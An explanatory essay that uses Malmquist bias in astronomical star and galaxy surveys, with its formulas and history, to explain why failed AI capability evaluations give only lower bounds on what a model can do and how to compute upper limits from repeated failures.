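# Malmquist Bias in AI Capability Evaluations: How a Test's Detection Limit Hides Weak Capabilities

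## What star surveys and capability evaluations measure

A star catalogue lists the objects that a telescope detected, and a report on an AI model's capabilities lists the tasks that the model completed during testing. Readers tend to assume that a star or capability that isn't listed doesn't exist. In astronomy that is often a mistake, because every telescope has a detection limit, the weakest signal it can register, and many stars are too faint to reach it.

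Malmquist bias is the over-representation of luminous objects in a sample chosen by apparent brightness. It is named after the Swedish astronomer Gunnar Malmquist, who described the effect in 1922 and derived a correction for it. Astronomy Notes' *What is a "Typical" Star?* demonstrates the bias with data from the Hipparcos satellite. The 100 stars that look brightest from Earth are mostly very luminous, while the 100 nearest stars, all within 7.63 parsecs (about 25 light-years), are mostly cool and faint. Anyone who had only the first list would badly misjudge the typical star, even if every measurement on the list were correct.

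Astronomers also sometimes suspect the bias in results that turn out to be correct. In the 1970s and 1980s, some of them inferred a large structure, the Great Attractor, from the shared motion of the galaxies around our own. Universe Today's *The Hardest Bias in Astronomy* recounts that for more than a decade, many colleagues objected that the surveys had caught only the brightest galaxies and that the motion would average out in a fuller census. The detection limit was a reason to doubt the result, but it took deeper surveys to show that the Great Attractor was real.

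A model that fails a test may lack the ability, or the test may be too insensitive to detect it, much as a survey can miss a faint star. It is less clear whether the astronomers' reasoning applies to capabilities, because a capability, unlike a star, is not an object with a position in space.

### Luminosity, brightness and the magnitude scale

A star's luminosity is the total energy it emits per second. Its apparent brightness is the energy that reaches a given area on Earth, say one square metre, each second. OpenStax's *The Brightness of Stars* puts the luminosity of Sirius, the brightest star in the night sky, at about 25 times the Sun's, yet the Sun looks enormously brighter because it is so close. Light from a star spreads over a sphere whose area grows with the square of the distance, so (ignoring dust along the way)

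$$b = \frac{L}{4\pi d^2}$$

where $b$ is the apparent brightness, $L$ the luminosity and $d$ the distance. This is the inverse-square law. At twice the distance a star looks four times dimmer, and at three times the distance nine times dimmer.

A dim star may therefore be a feeble one nearby or a powerful one far away, and its brightness alone does not tell an astronomer which. The formula also shows what a detection limit does. If a telescope registers nothing below some brightness $b_{\min}$, it can detect a star out to the distance

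$$d_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{L}{4\pi b_{\min}}}$$

and no farther. A star 100 times as luminous as another stays detectable out to ten times the distance. The naked eye is a telescope with a very poor limit. Stars with between a hundredth and a ten-thousandth of the Sun's luminosity are very common, according to University of Central Florida's *The Stars*, but even one at the top of that range would have to lie within five light-years for a person to see it unaided. Only three stars are that close, and the nearest, Proxima Centauri, is too feeble to see without a telescope anyway.

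Astronomers usually state brightness in magnitudes, a scale that goes back to the Greek astronomer Hipparchus. Around 150 BCE he sorted nearly 1,000 stars by eye into six classes, with the brightest in the first and the barely visible in the sixth. Nineteenth-century measurements showed that a first-magnitude star delivers about 100 times as much light as a sixth-magnitude one, and astronomers then fixed the ratio: a difference of five magnitudes is a factor of exactly 100 in brightness. One magnitude is the fifth root of that, about 2.5. In general

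$$m_1 - m_2 = 2.5 \log_{10}\left(\frac{b_2}{b_1}\right)$$

Brighter stars have smaller magnitudes. Sirius has magnitude −1.5 and Polaris 2.0, a difference of 3.5, so Sirius looks about 25 times brighter. If a star moved ten times farther away, it would look 100 times dimmer and its magnitude would go up by 5. The scale is logarithmic, which keeps the numbers manageable. Sky & Telescope's *The Stellar Magnitude System* gives a range of 58 magnitudes from the Sun to the faintest objects that the Hubble Space Telescope has detected.

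### From one task to a verdict on a model

A capability evaluation is a set of tasks used to find out what an AI model can do. For example, *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) tested models on building simulations of power electronics, the circuitry that converts electricity from one form to another. The model works as an agent, meaning that it uses software tools in a loop and decides for itself what to do next. Each run through the task is called an attempt, and it either passes or fails.

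Each attempt also has a token budget, which limits how much text the model can process before the software stops it. A token is a fragment of text, often a short word. Some evaluators count everything the model reads and writes, while the simulation experiments capped the output. One model passed 1 of 48 attempts with a budget of 115,000 output tokens, and 32 of 62 with 230,000.

Those counts are estimates of a success probability, the chance that one attempt succeeds under stated conditions. The estimates are about 2% with the smaller budget and 52% with the larger. The model was the same in both series, so the probability depends heavily on the conditions. A reader who saw only the first series would probably have concluded that the model could not do the job.

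The evaluator chooses how to summarize the attempts as a score. Averaging over all of them gives the 2%. Another common rule, pass@k, counts a task as solved if any of $k$ attempts succeeds, so a single lucky run can earn full marks for a task that would otherwise count as failed. Both summaries are legitimate, but they measure different things. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) addresses this choice. It separates average performance from the best an agent can do with enough resources to get past incidental obstacles, and argues that the best case gives early warning of abilities about to become widespread.

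Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the work of getting a model to perform at its best, through prompts, tools, extra training and computing effort. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that weak elicitation can miss abilities a model does not display under default settings. It also warns that an evaluator who keeps adjusting prompts against the same test questions can end up with an inflated score that holds only for those questions, so it recommends tuning on one part of the tasks and reporting results on another. Extra training also changes the model, so it may teach an ability as well as reveal one. Astronomers do not have this problem, because a longer exposure does not change the star.

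Much of this matters beyond specialists because developers act on negative results. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets capability thresholds in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The company commits not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a "Critical" capability requires safeguards even during development. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had until then been confident its models were safe to deploy in these areas because of the models' own limitations. The evidence for those limitations came from evaluations.

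By July 2026 that reasoning applied to fewer capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and concludes that none reaches High in AI self-improvement. A month later, after several days of internal tests on a model called Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. This is a weaker claim than saying that Astra has such capabilities, but a much more worrying one than saying that it lacks them.

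Governments also rely on such tests. The UK's AI Security Institute runs its own, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evidence that evaluation results are valid and reproducible. But *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that current tests were in general "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability".

### Selection functions and completeness

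Astronomers describe what a survey can and cannot detect with a selection function. Rix, Hogg and colleagues (2021), in *Selection Functions in Astronomical Data Modeling*, define it as the probability $S(q)$ that an object with attributes $q$ will appear in a given catalogue, where $q$ might stand for brightness, colour and position on the sky. It connects the population to the record:

$$d\Lambda(q) = M(q)\, S(q)\, dq$$

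Here $M(q)$ is the density of objects that a theory predicts at each value of $q$, and $d\Lambda(q)$ is the number that the catalogue should contain in a small range around $q$. If a theory predicts 1,000 stars in a narrow range of brightness and $S$ is 0.2 there, the catalogue should list about 200 of them. Its completeness for such stars, meaning the share of real stars it detects, is 20%. Where $S$ is zero, the catalogue will be empty whatever the theory predicts, so the absence of stars is not evidence for or against the theory.

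The selection function must therefore be defined for objects outside the catalogue, including hypothetical ones. Rix and colleagues add that astronomers need it just as much when a long search for something rare finds only one example, or none. Evaluators need much the same kind of function when a test for a dangerous ability comes back negative.

Astronomers can find $S$ either by comparing the catalogue with a better instrument's observations of the same patch of sky or by working it out from how the survey operates. Both are difficult, and very few surveys have a limit as simple as a single brightness. For Gaia, the European satellite that has mapped over a billion stars, $S$ also depends on how the satellite scans the sky and how crowded each region is. *A selection function toolbox for subsets of astronomical catalogues* (2021) distinguishes the part of a selection function that can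 be determined from a survey's documentation from the part that remains unknown, such as the chance that bad weather prevented an observation.

For an evaluation, the same quantity is the probability that it detects a capability with given properties. The documented part includes the budget, the tools and the number of attempts. A provider may also serve a degraded version of a model, which can affect an evaluation much as bad weather affects a star survey. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that this may happen because of a software bug or a configuration change, and that overall results may not reveal it.

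Completeness is harder to apply to capability evaluations than to star surveys because it requires a total to measure against. An astronomer can in principle count every star in a region, but it is unclear what it would mean to count every mathematical ability that a model has. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design*, a textbook chapter on evaluation, distinguishes between the capability that an evaluator has in mind, the range of tasks that the evaluator accepts as measuring it, and the finite set of tasks on a particular test. The capability is always broader than either set of tasks. An evaluator can estimate a test's completeness over a defined population of tasks, but a figure for "capabilities" in general would depend on how someone had divided them up.

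### Missing stars and failed attempts

*Statistical Methods for Astronomy* (Feigelson and Babu, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of gap that undetected objects can leave in the data, depending on how the astronomer searched. In a survey of the open sky, a star below the detection limit never enters the catalogue, so the astronomer doesn't know its properties or even how many such stars there are. Such data are called truncated, and Malmquist bias arises from this truncation.

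Suppose that the astronomer instead starts from a list of known stars and points an X-ray telescope at each. Some stars give no detectable signal, but they stay on the list, and the astronomer records an upper limit for each, which is the largest X-ray brightness the star could have without being detected. These data are censored, and statisticians have well-established methods for them. Many of the methods come from medical research, where a patient who is still alive at the end of a five-year study has a survival time of at least five years. Truncation is harder to treat because less is known about the full population.

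Evaluations produce both censored and truncated data. When the software stops a simulation run at 115,000 tokens, the observation is censored, because the failed attempt remains in the record and the evaluator knows it would have needed more than 115,000 tokens to succeed, if it could have succeeded at all. An ability for which nobody wrote a task is truncated, because it leaves no record. Automatic grading makes some of these truncations more likely, since it favours abilities that a machine can score. The Singapore document reports that developers and users often discover unexpected capabilities only after a system is in use, as one would expect if test suites truncate.

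A failed attempt is censored only if the model would have succeeded with a larger budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a failure may mean only that the model ran out of budget. It may also mean that the model was making no progress. In a joint testing exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model hit its limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts at a set of cybersecurity problems, and doubling the limit made little difference. If a model cannot do a task, there is no number of tokens at which it succeeds, whereas a star with an X-ray upper limit does have an X-ray brightness, though it may be zero.

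"Malmquist bias" is still an astronomer's term. Machine-learning theorists cite it as an example from astronomy, as *Linear Regression with Unknown Truncation Beyond Gaussian Features* (2026) does when introducing truncated data. Evaluators usually speak of under-elicitation, or describe results as lower bounds on capability. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about what a model can do, without an account of the elicitation, is really a claim about a testing configuration.

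OpenAI's framework, in a passage reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* agrees that evaluations give lower bounds but objects that the whole purpose of testing for danger is to get an upper bound. The objection seems right. An astronomer who fails to detect a known star can publish an upper limit on its signal because the weakest signal the telescope would have registered is known. An evaluator who wants to do the same for a model needs to know the weakest capability the test would have detected.

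## How a brightness limit distorts a census of stars

A survey with a fixed limit on apparent brightness has a different limit on luminosity at every distance. A hypothetical catalogue with two kinds of star shows how badly this can distort a census.

Suppose that a luminous star emits 100 times as much energy as a faint one, that faint stars are 100 times as common, and that both kinds are spread evenly through space. By the inverse-square law, the survey detects luminous stars out to ten times the distance, and therefore in 1,000 times the volume. Distances in the table are multiples of the farthest distance at which the survey detects a faint star. A sphere with that radius contains 100 faint stars and one luminous one.

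| | Faint stars | Luminous stars |
|---|---|---|
| Luminosity | 1 | 100 |
| Greatest distance of detection | 1 | 10 |
| Volume searched | 1 | 1,000 |
| Stars per unit of volume | 100 | 1 |
| Stars in the catalogue | 100 | 1,000 |

Faint stars make up 99% of the stars in space but only 9% of the catalogue. The average star in space is about twice as luminous as a faint star, while the average star in the catalogue is 91 times as luminous. The catalogue lists only 100 of the 100,000 faint stars in the larger sphere, a completeness of 0.1%.

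A more sensitive telescope would leave the proportions just as distorted. If it could detect stars 100 times dimmer, both spheres would grow to 1,000 times their volume, and the catalogue would list 1,000 times as many stars of each kind. Even with over a million stars, the astronomer would still conclude that faint ones are rare.

Real surveys can be more lopsided than this. According to University of Alabama course notes, the volumes sampled at different luminosities in one catalogue of bright galaxies differ by a factor of about a million.

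### The shift in the average magnitude

Even stars of a single type differ somewhat in luminosity. Astronomers express luminosity as absolute magnitude, $M$, which is the magnitude a star would have at a distance of 10 parsecs. Its relation to the apparent magnitude $m$ is

$$m - M = 5\log_{10}\left(\frac{d}{10\ \text{parsecs}}\right)$$

and a smaller $M$ means a more luminous star.

Suppose that the absolute magnitudes of a class of stars follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean $M_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose also that the stars are spread evenly through space, and that the survey detects every star brighter than a limit $m_{\lim}$ and none fainter. Setting $m = m_{\lim}$ in the equation above gives the greatest distance at which a star of magnitude $M$ is detectable. The volume within that distance is proportional to the distance cubed, and therefore to $10^{-0.6M}$.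 A star one magnitude more luminous is thus detectable in about four times the volume.

The number of stars in the catalogue at each $M$ is the number per unit of volume multiplied by the volume searched:

$$N(M) \propto \exp\left[-\frac{(M-M_0)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right] \times 10^{-0.6M}$$

Since $0.6 \ln 10 = 1.382$, the second factor equals $e^{-1.382M}$. Adding the exponents and completing the square gives

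$$N(M) \propto \exp\left[-\frac{\left(M-(M_0-1.382\,\sigma^2)\right)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right]$$

This is another Gaussian with the same width and a different centre, so the mean absolute magnitude in the catalogue is

$$\langle M\rangle = M_0 - 1.382\,\sigma^2$$

The British astronomer Arthur Eddington published this result in 1914 while checking whether selection alone could explain the division of stars into giants and dwarfs, according to Teerikorpi (2015) in *Eddington-Malmquist bias in a cosmological context*.

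*The ultracool-field dwarf luminosity-function and space density* (2010) covers very cool, faint stars and brown dwarfs, which are too small to sustain hydrogen fusion. Objects of the same colour differ in luminosity because they differ in age and composition, and because some are unrecognised pairs. The paper uses a spread of $\sigma = 0.5$ magnitudes. The shift is then $1.382 \times 0.25 = 0.35$ magnitudes, which makes the typical dwarf in the catalogue about 37% more luminous than the typical dwarf in space. The catalogue also contains about 27% more dwarfs than it would if all of them had the mean magnitude, so an astronomer who ignored the spread would overestimate how common they are. Estimates of $\sigma$ range from 0.2 to 0.8 magnitudes, and the shift grows from 0.06 to 0.88 magnitudes over that range.

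The limit $m_{\lim}$ does not appear in the result. *Mathematics of Statistical Parallax and the Local Distance Scale* concludes that the same correction therefore applies to a sample of any depth, even to a single star. The bias can't be detected from the shape of the catalogue's distribution, which is still a bell curve of the right width, but with its mean shifted.

### Malmquist's general relation

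Stars do not fill space evenly. The Milky Way, for instance, thins out above and below its disc. In work published in 1920 and 1922, Malmquist replaced the assumption of even density with a quantity that astronomers can measure. Let $a(m)$ be the number of stars per unit of magnitude that a survey counts at apparent magnitude $m$. The mean absolute magnitude of the stars observed at that $m$ is

$$\langle M\rangle_m = M_0 - \sigma^2\,\frac{d \ln a(m)}{dm}$$

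The derivation is short. Write $\mu$ for the difference $m - M$, which depends only on distance, and $F(\mu)$ for the number of stars at each value of $\mu$. With $\phi$ for the Gaussian distribution of absolute magnitudes, the count at $m$ adds up the contributions from all distances:

$$a(m) = \int \phi(m-\mu)\,F(\mu)\,d\mu$$

Differentiating a Gaussian multiplies it by $-(M-M_0)/\sigma^2$. The derivative of the count is therefore

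$$\frac{da}{dm} = -\frac{a(m)}{\sigma^2}\left(\langle M\rangle_m - M_0\right)$$

and rearranging gives Malmquist's relation.

The slope matters because a star of a given apparent magnitude can be either unusually luminous and far away or unusually faint and nearby. If there are more distant stars than nearby ones, the luminous stars outnumber the faint ones at that magnitude. When stars are spread evenly through space, the count rises as $10^{0.6m}$, the slope of its natural logarithm is 1.382, and the general formula reduces to Eddington's.

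If the density of stars falls with distance $r$ as $r^{-\alpha}$, the relation becomes

$$\langle M\rangle_m = M_0 - 0.461\,(3-\alpha)\,\sigma^2$$

and the bias vanishes at $\alpha = 3$. To see why, compare the shell of space between 10 and 20 parsecs with the shell between 20 and 40. The second has eight times the volume. If density falls as the cube of distance, it is also eight times as sparse, and the two shells contain equal numbers of stars. Luminous interlopers from farther away then exactly balance feeble ones from nearer. With a density that fell still faster, the stars at a given apparent magnitude would be less luminous than average.

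The outer halo of the Milky Way comes close to this condition, since it thins roughly as the cube of distance. *Starcounts Redivivus. IV. Density Laws Through Photometric Parallaxes* found that the most distant stars needed hardly any correction, while nearer ones needed more. A survey deep enough to reach past the edge of a population may also escape the bias, as *Measuring the Initial Mass Function of Low Mass Stars and Brown Dwarfs* (2012) notes, because there are no more distant stars to find. In a disc that thins exponentially, the size of the bias depends on the survey's limit, so *Distances and absolute magnitudes from trigonometric parallaxes* warns against applying the 1.382 formula blindly.

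Malmquist's relation still requires the Gaussian form, which makes the derivative simple, and a spread $\sigma$ known from elsewhere. If $\sigma$ is zero, every star has the same luminosity and there is no bias. The relation also requires $M_0$ and $\sigma$ to be the same at every distance, since otherwise some of the difference between the catalogue and the population might be real. Malmquist originally assumed that space is transparent, but he showed in 1936 that the relation also holds with dust along the way, and Teerikorpi extends it to an expanding universe. Dust and expansion alter the counts, so the slope measured from those counts already includes their effects. Teerikorpi cautions that measuring the slope accurately requires a lot of data, and that luminous objects such as galaxies rarely have the same Gaussian distribution near and far.

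### A false trend with distance

Malmquist's relation concerns stars of the same apparent magnitude. Astronomers also use the name "Malmquist bias" for an effect among stars at the same distance, and the double meaning has caused much confusion.

At a given distance $d$, a survey loses every star fainter than the absolute magnitude $M_{\lim}(d) = m_{\lim} - 5\log_{10}(d/10\ \text{parsecs})$. The mean of the stars that remain is

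$$\langle M\rangle_d = M_0 - \sigma\,\frac{\varphi(x)}{\Phi(x)}, \qquad x = \frac{M_{\lim}(d)-M_0}{\sigma}$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard Gaussian curve and $\Phi(x)$ is the area under it to the left of $x$, which here equals the survey's completeness at that distance. Close by, $\Phi$ is almost 1 and the bias is negligible. Where the limit coincides with the mean magnitude, the survey misses half the stars and the rest are on average $0.8\sigma$ too luminous. Beyond that the bias keeps growing.

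Butkevich, Berdyugin and Teerikorpi (2005), in *The absolute magnitude of K0V stars from Hipparcos data*, tested this on orange dwarfs, which are slightly cooler than the Sun. The Hipparcos satellite had measured their distances by parallax, the small yearly shift in a star's position as the Earth orbits the Sun. Among 126 stars, the more distant ones were clearly more luminous, although an orange dwarf's luminosity should not depend on its distance from the Earth. The astronomers fitted the curve to the 45 stars brighter than apparent magnitude 9 and obtained a true mean absolute magnitude of 5.81, with a spread of 0.33. The stars within 40 parsecs, where the survey seemed complete, gave 5.81 and 0.32.

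The same effect misled astronomers for decades about the expansion of the universe. Galaxies recede from us at speeds roughly proportional to their distances. The Hubble constant is the ratio of speed to distance, in kilometres per second per megaparsec (a million parsecs). Astronomers can easily measure a galaxy's speed from its spectrum. To estimate distances, they often calculated the average luminosity of nearby galaxies of one class and assumed that distant galaxies of that class had the same average. But the distant galaxies in a catalogue are the luminous ones. A galaxy one magnitude more luminous than assumed seems 37% closer than it is, which makes the estimated Hubble constant 58% too high. If the true value were 70, a sample with no bias nearby and a one-magnitude bias at its far edge would make the constant appear to rise with distance from 70 to 111.

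Tammann and Reindl (2012), in *Allan Sandage and the Distance Scale*, simulated 500 galaxies within 40 megaparsecs, with a spread in luminosity of one magnitude. In the full sample, luminosity did not change with distance. When galaxies fainter than apparent magnitude 14 were removed, the mean luminosity of the rest rose with distance by as much as one magnitude. The spread also shrank, because only the more luminous galaxies remained at large distances. This small scatter is misleading because it looks like evidence of a precise method. Tammann and Reindl report that it often persuaded astronomers that the bias was negligible.

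In the 1970s and 1980s, Allan Sandage argued for a Hubble constant near 55, and Gérard de Vaucouleurs for one between 90 and 110, which he thought varied with distance and direction. Tammann and Reindl attribute the disagreement mainly to de Vaucouleurs's failure to separate samples limited by brightness from samples limited by distance. Tammann was Sandage's long-standing collaborator, so this is one side's account, but others reached a similar view through their own mistakes. *Hubble law* (Paturel, Teerikorpi and Baryshev, 2018) describes how Paturel selected galaxies that closely resembled a well-measured neighbour, assumed that they shared its luminosity and got about 90. He could not imagine that such a simple method would give a wrong answer. After Teerikorpi pointed out the bias, their team obtained 63 or 72, depending on whose distances to nearby galaxies it used. *Kinematics of the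 Local Universe*, by Ekholm, Teerikorpi and colleagues, gives the cleanest comparison: removing the bias lowers the constant from about 100 to 72 when de Vaucouleurs's own nearby distances are used.

Sandage was right about the bias, but his value for the Hubble constant now looks too low. *Selection effects in correlated observations with application to distance-ladder observations* (Percival, 2026) cites a compilation that puts the constant at 73.50 ± 0.81. Correcting for selection does not correct errors in the distances to the nearby galaxies used to calibrate the whole scale.

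The bias at a given apparent magnitude can also affect the Hubble constant, even without producing a trend. Desmond, Stiskalek and colleagues (2025), in *The subtle statistics of the distance ladder*, object to calling this a selection effect because it arises even in a complete survey. There is more space farther away, so a galaxy with an uncertain distance is more likely to lie beyond its measured distance than in front of it. They calculate that an uncertainty of 0.1 magnitudes raises the constant by 0.64%, and unlike random error, this shift does not shrink as the sample grows. In simulations with 2,000 galaxies each, the shift averaged about three times the constant's stated uncertainty.

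Whether the bias is worth correcting therefore depends on the precision an astronomer wants. *Ho from Type Ia Supernovae* treats the bias as negligible when the spread is 0.2 magnitudes or less, as it is for these supernovae. By Eddington's formula, a spread of 0.2 magnitudes shifts distances by about 2.5%. That shift hardly mattered when estimates of the Hubble constant ranged from 55 to 110, but it is more than twice the uncertainty quoted today.

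### Noise at the detection limit

Malmquist bias occurs even if every brightness measurement is perfect, because the luminous stars in the catalogue really are luminous. Eddington bias comes from measurement errors. Random noise makes some stars seem brighter than they are and others dimmer, and near the detection limit this determines which ones enter the catalogue.

The errors do not cancel, because dim stars outnumber bright ones. Suppose 250 stars are up to one magnitude brighter than the limit and 1,000 are up to one magnitude dimmer, which is about the ratio if stars are spread evenly through space. If noise carries 10% of each group across the limit, the survey loses 25 stars and gains 100. It counts 325 stars instead of 250, and the 100 it gained are all recorded as brighter than they are.

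The two biases often occur together, and many astronomers use Malmquist's name for both. *The Luminosity and Mass Functions of Low-Mass Stars in the Galactic Disk* (2010), for example, describes distant stars as scattering into a survey through either real differences in luminosity or measurement error. Measuring the same stars again helps correct only the bias from measurement error. The stars that noise pushed over the limit will on average fall back to their true brightness, but those that entered the catalogue because they are luminous will be just as luminous the second time.

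Measuring again works only if the new errors are independent of the old ones. Percival examines a case where they may not be. Cepheids are pulsating stars whose periods reveal their luminosities, and much of the distance scale depends on them. Astronomers select Cepheids in visible light and then measure them in the infrared, but crowding by background stars can affect both observations. In Percival's illustration, a mild cut in visible light shifts the mean infrared magnitude by 0.04 but leaves the distribution almost perfectly Gaussian, so nobody would notice the cut from the measurements alone. Allowing for an unknown cut of this kind in the real data lowers the Hubble constant by 1.4, which is more than its quoted uncertainty. The evidence for such a cut is weak, between 1.3 and 2.3 standard deviations.

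### Volume-limited samples

The simplest remedy for the distance trend is to discard the distant part of the survey. The result, a volume-limited sample, covers only the region in which the survey would have detected every object of interest. In the invented catalogue, that region is the sphere in which faint stars are detectable. It contains 100 faint stars and one luminous one, which are the right proportions. But the astronomer has discarded 999 of the 1,100 stars and must judge the luminous kind from a single example.

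*The "Fork" Geometry in the DESI Main Survey DR1* (2026) describes the procedure for a modern galaxy survey, which measures distance by redshift, the stretching of light by cosmic expansion. The astronomer chooses a range of redshifts and calculates the absolute magnitude that corresponds to the survey's brightness limit at the far edge of that range. Galaxies less luminous than this are removed from the sample, even if they are close enough to detect. Extending the range to greater distances adds luminous galaxies but excludes more faint ones, so there is no single best cut. The sample is complete only above the chosen luminosity and contains no information about fainter galaxies.

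Keeping only the unbiased part of a sample can discard most of the data. Ekholm and colleagues describe a sample of 5,171 spiral galaxies from which an earlier analysis kept about 400. According to Butkevich and colleagues, only 10 to 20% of a sample typically remains. They also found it hard to tell where the unbiased region ended. When they tried different boundaries for their orange dwarfs, the mean fluctuated depending on which side a few bright stars fell. Paturel and colleagues still call the method the safest way to correct the Hubble constant, though they accept that it does not suit studies that need large samples, such as maps of how galaxies move. Two alternatives keep more of the data: fitting the theoretical bias curve to the whole sample, as with the orange dwarfs, or weighting each object by the volume in which the survey could have detected it. However, the curve's accuracy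 depends on its assumptions, and weighting cannot restore a kind of object that the survey never detected.

Because of these drawbacks, astronomers often use a volume-limited sample to check results from a larger one. *A MIGHTEE robust measurement of the star formation rate-radio correlation* (2026) reports a relation between how fast galaxies form stars and how strongly they emit radio waves. Two brightness limits alone could have produced such a relation, since distant galaxies must be luminous in both respects to be detected. The astronomers repeated the comparison in two volume-limited subsamples, and the relation held equally well. *Study of the anisotropy of cosmic expansion on ZTF type Ia supernovae* (2026) used the same check to investigate a bias in its own method, which looks for a difference in expansion between opposite sides of the sky. The method gave slightly biased answers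 in simulations. The same pattern of errors appeared in a volume-limited sample of about 1,000 supernovae, so Malmquist bias could not be the cause, and the astronomers attributed the errors to the timing of the observations. The smaller sample also gave a less precise result.

All of this requires measuring each object's distance without assuming its luminosity. From apparent brightness alone, an astronomer could not tell which stars are inside the volume. Parallax gives the distances to nearby stars, and redshift gives at least relative distances to galaxies.

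## What gives an evaluation a detection limit

The astronomers' reasoning can apply to an AI evaluation only if the evaluation has counterparts to apparent brightness, luminosity and distance. Success probability is the closest counterpart to apparent brightness, since the attempts measure it. The model's underlying skill corresponds to luminosity, and the effort a task demands corresponds to distance. A skilled model may fail a very demanding task, just as a luminous star may be too far away to detect.

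Designers of school and university exams have long used a formula of this kind, the Rasch model, which Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, adapt to AI models:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta - \delta$$

Here $p$ is the probability of success, $\theta$ is the ability of the test taker and $\delta$ is the difficulty of the question. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. Taking logarithms of the inverse-square law gives a similar equation, in which the logarithm of brightness equals a term for luminosity minus a term for distance. In both cases one observation gives information only about the difference, so a pass does not show whether the model is able or the question is easy.

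Evaluators therefore need a separate measure of difficulty. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses the time that people take. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) fits a curve that can be written as

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success fades as tasks get longer.

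If the odds of success followed an inverse-square law, $\beta$ would be 2 for every model. Raising the success probability from 50% to 80% raises the odds from 1 to 4, so the tasks would have to be half as long. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives lengths of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80% for the best model of early 2025. That is a factor of about four, so $\beta$ is about 1. For models from later that year, *BRIDGE* (2026) finds lengths of about 2 hours at 50% and 40 minutes at 80%, a factor of three, so $\beta$ is about 1.3. Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, but no fixed law describes how fast it falls.

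### Where the match is loose

Malmquist's formula describes stars of different luminosities scattered through a space whose volume grows as the cube of distance. An evaluation usually examines one model. That model's many abilities, some stronger than others, correspond to the stars, and the chosen list of tasks corresponds to space. Evaluators cannot use the factor of 1.382 in the astronomers' correction because it comes from the geometry of space. The number of weak abilities a test misses depends largely on how many hard tasks its designers included.

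Distance is also the same for every star in a given place, but the effort a task demands depends on who attempts it. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* points out that models struggle with some simple spatial reasoning but quickly finish other work that would take a person an extremely long time. The time a task takes people is a useful measure of difficulty on average, but it can be badly wrong for an individual task.

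Length is also hard to separate from other sources of difficulty. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) tested eight models on 120 tasks and measured each task's length from a reference solution. Counting the models' own actions would have been misleading, because a failing model may repeat itself until it runs out of steps. Success fell by 43 percentage points from the shortest tasks to the longest. But the longer tasks may also have required more searching or imposed stricter safety constraints, so the experiment does not show that length caused the failures.

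Even the wording of a question can change a model's score. Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models on eight kinds of task, using both standard questions and rephrased versions. Scores differed systematically between the two versions in 38 of the 56 model-task combinations, by as much as 15 percentage points.

Unlike astronomers, evaluators can also raise the signal. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 programming tasks. They varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token. Raising it from 0 to 1 increased one agent's success rate from 20.4% to 31.4%. A smaller temperature change made no clear difference to an agent based on another model. An evaluation's detection limit is therefore always specific to a particular set-up.

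### How much a string of failures rules out

Suppose that each attempt at a task succeeds with the same probability $p$, whatever happened in the other attempts. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, so $n$ attempts all fail with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a model succeeds at a task one time in ten, an evaluator who gives it five attempts will see no successes with probability $0.9^5$, or 59%. It takes 29 attempts to bring the chance of missing the ability below 5%.

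The selection function of this simple evaluation is the probability of at least one success, $S(p) = 1-(1-p)^n$. With five attempts, it is 97% when the success probability is 50%, 41% when it is 10% and 5% when it is 1%. The function has no sharp cutoff, since even a model with a 1% success probability may succeed on the first attempt. Evaluators must therefore choose where to set the detection limit, and a reasonable choice is the success probability at which the evaluation would detect the capability 95% of the time. The limit is higher if they require two successes before counting a task as solved.

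The same formula gives an upper limit after the attempts have failed. The larger $p$ is, the less likely the failures were. The 95% upper limit $p_u$ is the value at which $n$ failures would have had a probability of only 5%:

$$(1-p_u)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this limit for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a side effect. It equals the detection limit just defined, because an evaluation that detects an ability 95% of the time misses it 5% of the time.

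A simpler approximation works when $n$ is large. Taking logarithms gives $\ln(1-p_u) = \ln(0.05)/n$, and $\ln(0.05)$ is almost exactly −3. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p_u \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Doctors call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who report operations without complications, but only when there are more than 30 patients.

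| Attempts, all failed | Chance of this if the true success probability is 10% | Exact 95% upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 45% | 60% |
| 8 | 43% | 31% | 38% |
| 10 | 35% | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 4% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 3% | 3% |

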